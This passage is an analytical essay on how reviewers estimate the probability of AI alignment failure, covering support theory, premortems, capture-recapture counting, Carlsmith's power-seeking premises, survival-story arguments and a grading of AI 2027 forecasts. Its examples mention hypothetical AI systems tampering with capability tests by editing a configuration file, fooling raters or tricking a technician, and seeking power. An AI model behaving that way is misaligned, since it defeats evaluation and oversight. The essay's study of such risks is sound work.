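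Further experiments in the same paper suggest that this depends on knowledge. People who knew little about the subject were influenced by how easy the search felt, while people who knew more went by the reasons they recalled. Alignment researchers don't clearly belong to either group. They know a lot about training neural networks, but nobody has experience with a system that can deceive all its developers. The same researcher might go by the reasons they recall when judging how a reward could go wrong, and by how easy the search feels when judging what such a system might do.

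Reading somebody else's list differs from writing one because the reader doesn't have to search for the stories. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste in a salt bed by going through every way it could leak and explaining why each is improbable. The audience may conclude only that more things could go wrong than they had realized. A list of twelve failure stories might likewise alarm its readers but reassure its writer, who remembers how hard it was to find the last three. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but the possibility is a good reason to have someone other than the writer also estimate what the list leaves out.

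### Headings for causes nobody has thought of

If vague labels are part of the problem, replacing them with specific ones should help. A 1988 study by Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found that managers in the hospitality business also assigned too little probability to the catch-all category. Having managers name more causes themselves seems to have reduced this error but not eliminated it.

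The car experiments suggest a remedy that takes less work. When a tree listed a category without the detailed causes under it, people gave it about the same share as when they saw the details. A reviewer may therefore not need a complete story for every kind of failure. It might be enough to write down a good set of headings, including some that have no story yet, and estimate each one separately.

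The hard part is choosing headings that don't just repeat what the reviewer has already thought of. Slovic and colleagues list several kinds of failure that experts in other fields have tended to overlook. The questions in the last column apply this list to the video-rating proposal.

| What experts overlooked | Example | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed its problems | What if the developers misread a warning? |
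| How the parts work together | Loss of pressure in the DC-10 airliner's cargo hold could destroy vital controls | Can a fault in the predicting network mislead the network that predicts ratings? |
| Slow, cumulative harm | Scientists were slow to discover the effects of acid rain | Would raters notice harm that grows over ten years? |
| How people respond to safety measures | Dams and levees encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose | Will developers stop visiting the site once they trust the cameras? |
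| A shared cause of failure | One fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems | Do all the safety checks depend on the same training data? |

A list like this can still be incomplete, and experts may not be able to tell. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, points out that many safety arguments depend on a complete list of possible failures, although omissions are particularly hard to find. He suggests that an expert who calls a fault tree complete is probably relying on experience of complete and incomplete trees for similar systems. Gaining that experience requires seeing many similar cases and finding out afterwards what was missing. Nobody can have done this for AI systems far more capable than any yet built.

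Strigini also argues that it is more reasonable to trust an expert who expects a system to miss a very demanding target than one who expects it to succeed. The first expert has probably seen projects fail in that way, while the second would need to have seen several similar systems achieve extreme reliability. This applies quite well to alignment proposals, because a reviewer who has found a failure story can show it to others, who can check each step. A reviewer who says "I can't think of any more" is making a claim about all possible stories, and others have little to check it against.

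A record of past failures can sometimes account for causes that people miss. According to Slovic and colleagues, about 1 in 300 new dams failed when their reservoirs were first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for new dams. A US congressional committee blamed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam on engineers who were certain they had solved the serious problems that came up during construction. The 1 in 300 figure counts failures from all causes, foreseen or not, so it already includes the catch-all. There is no such record for very capable AI systems.

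### The premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. Its advocates often say that imagining a future failure as having already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it.

The claim goes back to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but they measured how many reasons people gave for an event and what kind, not whether the reasons were correct. They told some people that the event had definitely happened or definitely would happen, and others only that it might. People gave more reasons when the event was certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference by itself. So the paper supports telling reviewers to treat the failure as certain, but a longer list of reasons could include bad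 ones.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than alternatives such as listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with, and an experiment with a hypothetical plan can't show how well the plan would have worked.

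A premortem may also lower confidence simply because it asks people to explain a failure. Explaining an outcome can make it seem more likely, whether the reasons are good or bad, as it did for the baseball fans and the Expos.

This matters less under the consistency standard, because a reviewer can check each story for contradictions and reject any that have them. Under the probability standard, it would be safer to use a premortem to collect stories and then ask people who didn't take part how likely those stories are. A premortem would probably add little for a breaker like Christiano, who already starts by assuming that the algorithm fails. A builder who has spent months explaining why a proposal should work may gain more from it.

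Researchers could test whether premortems find real problems by planting known flaws in written proposals. Some reviewers would hold a premortem on the proposals, others would criticise them without one for the same length of time, and the researchers would count how many flaws each group found. They should also count false alarms, since a reviewer could find every planted flaw by objecting to every sentence.

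### Comparing two independent lists

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how much they have both missed by comparing what each found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Software engineers have adapted the method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

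Suppose one reviewer writes down 12 failure stories and another writes down 10, and 4 appear on both lists. If the second reviewer's stories are a fair sample of all the stories there are, then the first reviewer, who found 4 out of those 10, probably found about 4 out of 10 of the total. Call the total N. Then

12 / N = 4 / 10, so N = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different stories, so they have missed about 12. They needed both lists to work this out, but they didn't have to judge how difficult the search felt.

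The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 3 shared stories instead of 4, it would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24. The reviewers also have to decide what counts as the same story. If one writes that the system changes a configuration file and the other writes that it tricks a technician, they could count these as two stories or as two versions of one, and their choice changes the estimated total.

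A more serious problem is that some stories are much easier to think of than others. Suppose everybody in the field knows the 4 shared stories, so both reviewers were bound to name them. The reviewers' overlap is then very weak evidence about how many obscure stories there are. Without the famous ones, one list has 8 stories and the other has 6, with none in common. If there were 60 obscure stories, all equally hard to think of, two lists of that length would have no story in common about 41 percent of the time. The lists are therefore consistent with a total of 64 stories, of which the reviewers have missed 46 rather than 12.

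The estimate will generally be too low when both reviewers tend to think of the same stories, as people who have read the same papers and worked in the same office probably do. It can be too high if the reviewers agree beforehand that one will look for failures in training and the other for failures after deployment, because they will then find few of the same stories even if they search thoroughly.

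It therefore makes sense to choose two reviewers with different backgrounds, give them the same task, and keep them from talking until both lists are finished. They can then repeat the calculation without the stories that anyone would have named. If the remaining lists don't overlap, the formula involves dividing by zero, and the reviewers can't use the lists to set an upper limit on how many stories are missing.

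Even a good estimate of the number of missed stories doesn't show how probable they are. Twelve missed stories might have a combined probability of 1 percent or 50 percent, so under the probability standard the reviewer still has to decide how much probability to assign to the catch-all. Under the consistency standard, one missed story can be enough to reject the proposal, so an estimate of twelve would be a strong reason to keep looking.

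## Combining the stories into a verdict on the proposal

A reviewer who has judged several failure stories one at a time still has to decide how likely the proposal is to fail at all. People make predictable mistakes at this step, even when they know every number they need.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets, some on a single event and others on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets, which involved drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw.

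| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw seven reds in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw at least one red in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on a single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red. Both times they chose the less likely event. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people anchored on the chance of red in each draw, which was 90 percent for seven in a row and 10 percent for at least one.

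The same numbers can describe a proposal that needs all seven of its parts to work, when each has an independent 90 percent chance of working. Its success is like drawing seven reds in a row, which has a probability of 48 percent. Its failure is like drawing at least one red in seven tries, which has a probability of 52 percent. Someone with the usual preferences would rather bet on the proposal's success than on a coin toss, and would rather bet on a coin toss than on the proposal's failure, although failure is the most likely of the three. Tversky and Kahneman similarly expected people to underestimate the risk that a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, will fail.

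But a failure story is a chain of steps too, so reviewers can overrate its probability through the same error. A reviewer can therefore overrate every story on a list and still underrate the chance that the proposal fails. If ten independent routes to failure each have a probability of 5 percent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40 percent. A reviewer might put each route at 10 percent, double the correct figure, but then judge the whole list at a glance and estimate the total at 15 percent, less than half the correct figure.

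The 40 percent figure assumes that the routes are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that at least one of them happens can be anywhere from the probability of the most likely route to the sum of all the probabilities, here 5 to 50 percent. If all ten routes depend on the same hidden flaw in the training data, they will tend to happen together or not at all, and the combined chance will be close to 5 percent. A reviewer should therefore ask what the stories have in common before combining them.

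### Averaging instead of multiplying

In Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, 29 students, mostly in psychology, watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. Their estimates were 18 percentage points too high on average. After watching more draws, they got better at telling which pairs were more likely, but their estimates were still 17 points too high.

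Nilsson and colleagues found that most participants seemed to take an average of the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one. Suppose one box gives a solid marble half the time and the other 80 percent of the time. The chance of two solid marbles is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. An average that gives the lower number four-fifths of the weight is 56 percent, which is higher than the chance of getting a solid marble from the first box alone. Averaging would be a particular problem with long failure stories, because the product shrinks with each uncertain step, while an average never falls below the probability of the least likely step.

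In a second experiment, people overestimated less when they had a memory aid showing the probabilities of the separate events. A reviewer can get similar help by writing a probability beside each step and multiplying them. But this may not suit every case. Beyth-Marom (1981) concluded in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* that people use different strategies in different situations, so there may be no single error to correct.

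### Support theory

A verdict also depends on how finely the reviewer has divided up each side. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support, is how strong the evidence for each description seems to the person judging it. This depends on what the description brings to mind. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the example of "Joe will fly to Miami this year". Replacing this with "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure" should increase its support, because people notice reasons they had overlooked or give more weight to the ones they already had in mind.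 Judging the business trip and the holiday separately, and then adding, should increase the support further.

The table uses invented numbers to show what this could do to a review. It assumes that unpacking either side doubles its support.

| What the reviewer unpacks | Support for failure | Support for success | Judged chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Failure only | 4 | 6 | 40% |
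| Success only | 2 | 12 | 14% |
| Both sides | 4 | 12 | 25% |

The proposal is the same in every row. A breaker who lists ways to fail raises the reviewer's estimate of the chance of failure, and a builder who lists ways to succeed lowers it, even if neither tells the reviewer anything new.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. The doctors were told that she had only one condition, so their probabilities should add up to 100 percent. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more named conditions on their list, including appendicitis.

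Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 percent. Doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69 percent, counting the three extra conditions and the catch-all together. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31 percent on the short list to 16 percent on the long one. This result is similar to the one for the car that wouldn't start, but here doctors were making a diagnosis.

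In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes:

- he would die in hospital (14 percent on average)
- he would leave hospital but die within a year (26 percent)
- he would live for between one and ten years (55 percent)
- he would live for more than ten years (69 percent)

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, but the physicians' average probability estimates add up to 164 percent. Each physician had compared one specific outcome with a vague alternative, and the physicians gave the alternative too little probability. A team that gives each reviewer a different failure story to judge could end up with a total over 100 percent for the same reason.

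Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the same patient and found that they did not generally overrate whichever outcome they were asked about. Those who judged his chance of surviving his hospital stay said 78 percent on average, and those who judged his chance of dying there said 21 percent, which adds up to 99 percent. A reviewer whose answers to "will it fail?" and "will it work?" add up to 100 percent may still be biased by detail, because both questions leave the details equally vague.

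Unpacking can change decisions as well as estimates. When a case description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause of a patient's headache and fever, 20 percent of medical students recommended a brain scan. The share was 32 percent when the description mentioned sinusitis and four other possibilities, although both versions included a statement that many diagnoses were possible.

Knowing more about each possibility can push the sum of people's probability estimates further above 100%. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people judged the guilt of five murder suspects. The probabilities added up to more when the case file contained stronger evidence against every suspect. One explanation is that when the evidence against one suspect is strong, people don't consider the others individually. A reviewer who has just studied a strong failure story may likewise treat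 all other outcomes, including success, as a single vague alternative.

### When a list makes failure seem less likely

More detail can leave an estimate unchanged or even lower it. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples of an event did not change its judged probability, while listing untypical ones lowered it. In an experiment of this kind, students thought "death from a natural cause" more probable than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Naming two rare causes may have made the students think of the whole category as rare.

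In six studies, Redden and Frederick's *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011) reports that adding detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people would have thought of the details anyway. A longer description is harder to take in, and people seem to treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable.

These results contradict the simple version of support theory, and the doctors' estimates don't resolve the conflict. The doctors with the long list gave each diagnosis its own probability, which the researchers then added up, whereas the students judging causes of death gave one probability to the whole list. Reviewers may therefore be most likely to inflate the total when they rate each story separately. A breaker who reads out six strange failures and ends with "or something else" might even make failure seem less likely than if they had just said the method could fail.

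### Looking for a lost hunter

Search and rescue teams have to leave some probability for places they haven't named. They split the search area into segments and give each one a probability, and they give another to "the rest of the world", which is everywhere outside the search area. As they search segments without finding anyone, the probability that the missing person is in the rest of the world goes up.

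Suppose the team thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the person is outside the area, and a full search of the area would have a 70 percent chance of finding someone inside it. If the search finds nobody, the chance that the person is outside rises to

0.2 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 45 percent.

If the team had started with a 5 percent probability that the person was outside the search area, that probability would rise to only about 15 percent, and they would probably search the same area again. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) says that long delays in finding people most often happen because the person has left the search area and planners are slow to look outside it. Developers looking for the cause of an AI system's bad behaviour could similarly keep rechecking familiar causes if they initially gave unfamiliar ones too little probability.

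Hill gave 32 men experienced in planning searches a map and a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. They all estimated the chance that he was inside the search area and the chance that he had left it. Half of them then assigned probabilities to five segments of the area, and the other half assigned probabilities to five ways he could have left it. Finally, everyone made the first two estimates again.

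| What planners unpacked | Chance he had left, before | Chance he had left, after |
|---|---|---|
| Places inside the area | 16% | 14% |
| Ways out of the area | 19% | 22% |

The two groups moved in opposite directions, as support theory predicts, but not very far. Only 11 of the 32 planners showed the effect, and experience did not prevent it. Eight of the 16 more experienced planners showed it, compared with three of the 16 less experienced ones, though Hill warns that this difference could be due to chance.

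The totals were further off. Planners who considered the five ways out first put the chance that he had left at 19 percent. They then gave the five routes probabilities that added up to 72 percent on average, but when they judged the overall chance again, they said 22 percent. Listing the routes had little effect on their overall judgement, which stayed far below the total. A reviewer who adds up separately judged failure stories could be making a bigger mistake than one whose overall impression has shifted a little.

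In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Japan and Canada, including Quebec's possible secession. After imagining how various futures could come about, the experts tended to find many of them more likely, and the probabilities they gave added up to more than 100 percent. Tetlock's "foxes", experts who draw on many different ideas, were generally better forecasters than his "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea. But the scenario exercises affected the foxes more and made their forecasts less accurate. Their openness to many possibilities may have made each new story easier to believe.

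### A few scenarios, each very improbable

An estimate can also be wrong when the arithmetic is correct. For example, a developer might publish a safety report with five detailed failure scenarios and show that each has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Readers who find these scenarios plausible may mistake them for the most likely ways the proposal could fail, and conclude that it is very safe.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a sufficiently detailed scenario is improbable whether the proposal is safe or not. As with the camera story, thousands of improbable versions can add up to a large risk, and the safety report covers only five. Adding more detail to each scenario would make it less probable and the report even more reassuring, without making the proposal any safer.

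The conjunction error makes this worse. A reader may know that the report could have left something out, but still feel that a vivid, coherent scenario must account for a large part of the risk. To check, the reader can take the most probable scenario on the list and try to think of another, perhaps a less detailed one, that is at least as probable. If they can, they add it to the list and try again. For example, "the system finds some way to fool the raters" would probably be more likely than any scenario that names a particular configuration file.

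### Many cautious guesses multiplied together

Yudkowsky describes a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who doubts a claim breaks it into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a tiny number. His best-known example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50 percent chance at each stage gave Trump an overall chance of about 2 percent, but he won the nomination.

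Yudkowsky gives three reasons why such numbers tend to be too low:

- People forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so he is more likely to survive the fifth.
- People avoid saying that a step is nearly certain. Ten steps at 80 percent give about 11 percent, but ten steps at 95 percent give about 60 percent.
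- The outcome may be possible without some of the steps.

This seems to contradict Bar-Hillel's finding that people overestimate the probability of a chain of events, but her participants judged each chain as a whole, while Silver multiplied the probabilities of individual steps. Multiplying corrects for anchoring, but it also compounds errors, so if a reviewer's estimate for every step is a little too low, the result can be much too low.

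The label is also easy to misuse. Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Some claims also do need many uncertain things to be true. Anyone who objects to a small product should be able to say which step's probability is too low, or how the outcome could happen without that step.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to estimate the probability that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones were true.

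| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI systems that plan and act strategically become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
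| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, which requires only a modest change in his view of each premise. Raising every probability in the table by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100 percent, gives a total of about 13 percent, and lowering every one by ten points gives under 2 percent. Reviewers of the report gave totals from far below 1 percent to well over half.

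Carlsmith avoids the first of Yudkowsky's mistakes in principle, since he assumes at each step that the earlier ones have happened. It is less clear whether anyone can really do this. To judge the fifth premise, for example, a reviewer has to imagine a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI systems and still hasn't stopped them. Such a world may be worse at controlling AI than the reviewer's own, but it might also be on high alert.

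*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* criticises Carlsmith's report and similar forecasts for a different reason. It argues that dividing a failure story into a series of claims risks missing important dangers. In one of its scenarios, terrorists use an AI model for scientific help with an attack. This doesn't need an AI system that seeks power, so Carlsmith's premises leave it out. In another, people gradually hand control to systems that look well behaved, and then find that they can't take it back.

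This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 5 percent as the whole risk from AI. It is less fair to Carlsmith, who set out to estimate the risk from power-seeking systems. A reviewer of an alignment proposal could make the same mistake by calculating the chance of the best-known failure and presenting it as the chance of failure from any cause.

The same post points out that when one person's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, the mistake has to be obvious to everyone who could make it, not just to most people. If 20 developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent, but someone who pictures a single typical developer would put it at 5 percent.

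### Listing ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other side. They think that people find it too easy to dismiss stories of destruction as speculative, so they ask how humanity could survive, and argue that the answers are speculative too. They describe four survival stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
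- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They count humanity as destroyed if, at any time in the next few thousand years, people go extinct, nearly go extinct, or lose the ability to direct their own lives. Their figures are therefore not comparable with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070.

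The table shows three of the imaginary readers they use as examples. Each number is the chance that a survival story comes true if the ones above it have failed.

| | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 6% | 22% | 48% |

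To get the last row for the alignment fan, multiply the chances of failure: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. A reader who gives every story a 90 percent chance gets 1 in 10,000, while one who gives every story 10 percent gets 66 percent. (The paper also says that 25 percent for each story gives a risk of about 24 percent, but the correct figure is 32.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5 percent unless one is very confident in some of the survival stories. For example, if there is an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus happens, alignment and oversight together need at least a 75 percent chance of working to keep the risk below 5 percent.

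Support theory suggests that listing ways to survive should make survival seem more likely, which is the opposite of the paper's intended conclusion. But the paper also gives reasons to doubt each of the four ways it lists. A ban, for instance, would have to hold everywhere, even though every country would have an interest in breaking it. Reading the paper could therefore raise or lower someone's estimate of survival, and a useful test would be to ask people for an overall estimate before and after reading.

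Adding a premise to Carlsmith's chain makes its conclusion, catastrophe, less likely, whereas adding a survival story makes survival more likely. If a moderate optimist divided the four stories into eight and still gave each a 50 percent chance, the estimated risk would fall from 6 percent to 0.4 percent. Overly cautious estimates raise the estimated risk, because a reader who won't give any survival story more than 50 percent can't get the risk of all four failing below 6 percent.

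The stories also have to be judged in order. Cappelen and colleagues say that conflict between people and AI systems would make both alignment and oversight harder. So if alignment has failed, oversight is probably less likely to work. If the alignment fan gave oversight a 40 percent chance of working without considering alignment, and that chance should fall to 20 percent once alignment has failed, the risk rises from 22 to 29 percent.

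### What the critics of the survival stories said

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the four stories may not cover every way humanity could survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, where those on humanity's side restrain the others. If the list misses a way to survive, the calculation overestimates the chance of destruction, so its result is an upper bound. He suggested combining it with methods that estimate the risk more directly and may give a lower bound. Carlsmith's calculation is a natural choice, since it underestimates the risk if it misses a way to fail. Neither bound is reliable if its input probabilities are wrong.

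In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that they have overestimated it by much. They are happy to add Dung's story as a fifth. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. It would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that isn't on the list.

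The comparison seems too generous. People have been to many parties and know why guests don't turn up, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI. Even mechanics, who have seen many cars that won't start, gave too little probability to the causes missing from their list. How much Dung's story matters also depends on how likely it is. If the alignment fan gives it a 20 percent chance once the other four have failed, the risk falls from 22 to 17 percent, and at 50 percent it falls to 11.

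Another critic, Rory Svarc, argued that AI systems might not destroy people even if their goals conflict, since countries with conflicting goals mostly don't destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with this, but answer that countries are held back partly by fear of retaliation, which may not deter a far more powerful AI system. They add that their argument doesn't require alignment to be very unlikely, only that each difficulty lowers its chance by a few percentage points. This is a reasonable way to use a chain of difficulties, but the reader still has to decide how many points to subtract for each one, and the total is sensitive to those choices.

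### Adding up to 100 and unpacking both sides

A reviewer can catch some of these errors by listing all the proposal's possible outcomes together, including successes, and checking that their probabilities add up to 100 percent. This works only if the outcomes don't overlap. Two failure stories can both come true, so the reviewer might classify each failure by whichever problem causes serious harm first. The list also needs one entry for unnamed failures and another for unnamed ways to succeed.

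If the probabilities total 140 percent, dividing each by 1.4 corrects the sum but may leave their relative sizes wrong. The Stanford doctors knew that their probabilities had to add up to 100 percent, but they still gave gastroenteritis nearly twice as much probability on the short list as on the long one. Hill likewise points out that software that corrects search planners' totals can't undo the extra confidence the planners gained by thinking about one side in more detail.

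Redelmeier and colleagues therefore advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. A reviewer who has six failure stories and only "or it works" on the other side should ask the builder for specific ways the proposal could succeed. These should be realistic, since atypical examples can make the whole category seem less likely. The two lists need not be the same length, because some proposals have more ways to fail than to succeed.

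Hill considered asking search planners to start by listing the ways a missing person could have left the search area. He worried that this might make them give up on the area too soon, since searchers often walk past someone without seeing them. As a compromise, he suggested that half the planners list ways the person could have left and the other half list ways the person could still be there. Reviewers could do the same, with one group listing ways the proposal could fail and another listing ways it could work before they all estimate the chance of failure. If the two groups' estimates are far apart, they depend heavily on what each group was asked to imagine, and reporting both would be more honest than averaging them.

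## Checking failure stories against what later happened

A reviewer's probabilities can add up to 100 percent and still all be wrong. The surest way to check them is to write them down and compare them with what happens. Weather forecasters can do this every evening, but a reviewer of alignment proposals may wait years to learn whether a story was right, and by then may have forgotten exactly what they expected.

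### Keeping a record

A useful entry has a date, a deadline and a probability. It should also list the story's outcome, mechanism and details separately, because a story can be right about one and wrong about the others. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Part of the story | What the reviewer writes down | Probability within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A company's AI system tampers with a test of its abilities | 30% |
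| Mechanism | It does so because it can't do the task and tampering looks like another way to score well | 20% |
| Detail | It tampers by changing a configuration file | 4% |

Each row adds a claim to the ones above it, so the probabilities can't rise from one row to the next. If the system tampers with the test because an employee told it to, the reviewer predicted the outcome correctly but got the mechanism wrong.

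A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

One score is weak evidence of how accurate a reviewer's probabilities are, so the reviewer needs many. Of 20 unrelated stories with a probability of 30 percent each, about six should come true. Even if those probabilities are exactly right, fewer than three or more than nine stories would come true about 8 percent of the time.

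Many failure stories can't be scored because they describe what happens if developers follow a proposal, and developers never try most proposals. If a story ends with everyone dead, nobody would be alive to score the ending, so the reviewer has to score the earlier steps.

A record is less useful under the consistency standard, because a story that doesn't come true may still have been possible. Reviewers can learn of only one kind of mistake from the record, which is rejecting a story as contradictory when it later happens. Reviewers who use this standard should therefore keep the stories they rejected.

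Each prediction in the yearly State of AI Report (2026) has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and the team never edits the wording afterwards. Of ten forecasts from 2025, the team graded two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. The success rate is 20 percent if partial hits count as misses and 70 percent if they count as hits. The team grades its own forecasts and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

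### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this month-by-month scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its research, and by the end of 2027 it has a system far more intelligent than people. In one of the two endings, misaligned AI systems wipe out humanity.

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters, explained why the scenario was so detailed. Vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks working out specific hypotheses is valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. The group tried to make the scenario as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

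In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For the numerical predictions, it estimated that progress overall was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The table shows some of the individual results.

| | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 (up from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
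| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rival American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent, but weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The group preferred the first method, which gave them the lower grade, because they care more about what AI systems can do than about how much computing power companies buy.

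Even the prediction itself can be unclear. One measure was the length of coding tasks that AI systems complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time the task takes a person. Progress on this measure was slightly faster than in a typical run of the group's 2025 model with the scenario's timing, but only 66 percent as fast as on the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

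The most disputed number is uplift, meaning how much AI systems speed up AI software research. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift is the most important part of the forecast, and that by the group's own estimate it had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the figure was so low mainly because they now think uplift started lower than they had believed, and that it has grown about as fast as they expected. That is a reasonable defence of the predicted trend, but nobody can observe uplift directly, so they were comparing one educated guess with another.

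The group graded the scenario's other claims sentence by sentence and judged most of them to be on pace. They counted the prediction that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs as right in spirit, though they doubted that people used them that way much. They acknowledged that a long passage about how companies train AI systems was an easy success, because it was already true when they published it. One reader gave a B or B minus to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently," objecting that it didn't specify how often.

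The group graded the scenario again in the summer of 2026 and put progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up, because they had also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which were among the worst misses. They called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss" because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

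The forecasters' largest numerical error was about how much the public thinks about AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey they had chosen. AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. A reader replied that the people the forecasters talk to are unusually interested in AI, and that he trusted the survey more. One of the forecasters agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over his impressions if they had no other evidence. If forecasters can replace a measure after it contradicts their forecast, they can usually find one that makes the forecast look better.

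The group also used the grade to adjust its forecasts. In the scenario, AI systems go from automating all coding to far surpassing people during 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the world is following the same path, only more slowly.

Outside critics doubt that assumption. A reader of Second Thoughts called the scenario "really two stories", a fairly ordinary one until early 2027 and then a sudden leap in which AI takes over most office work. He argued that getting the first story right is little evidence for the second, and that the scenario doesn't explain how high test scores turn into real-world results. He also thought it badly underestimated public anger over mass unemployment. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model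 is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

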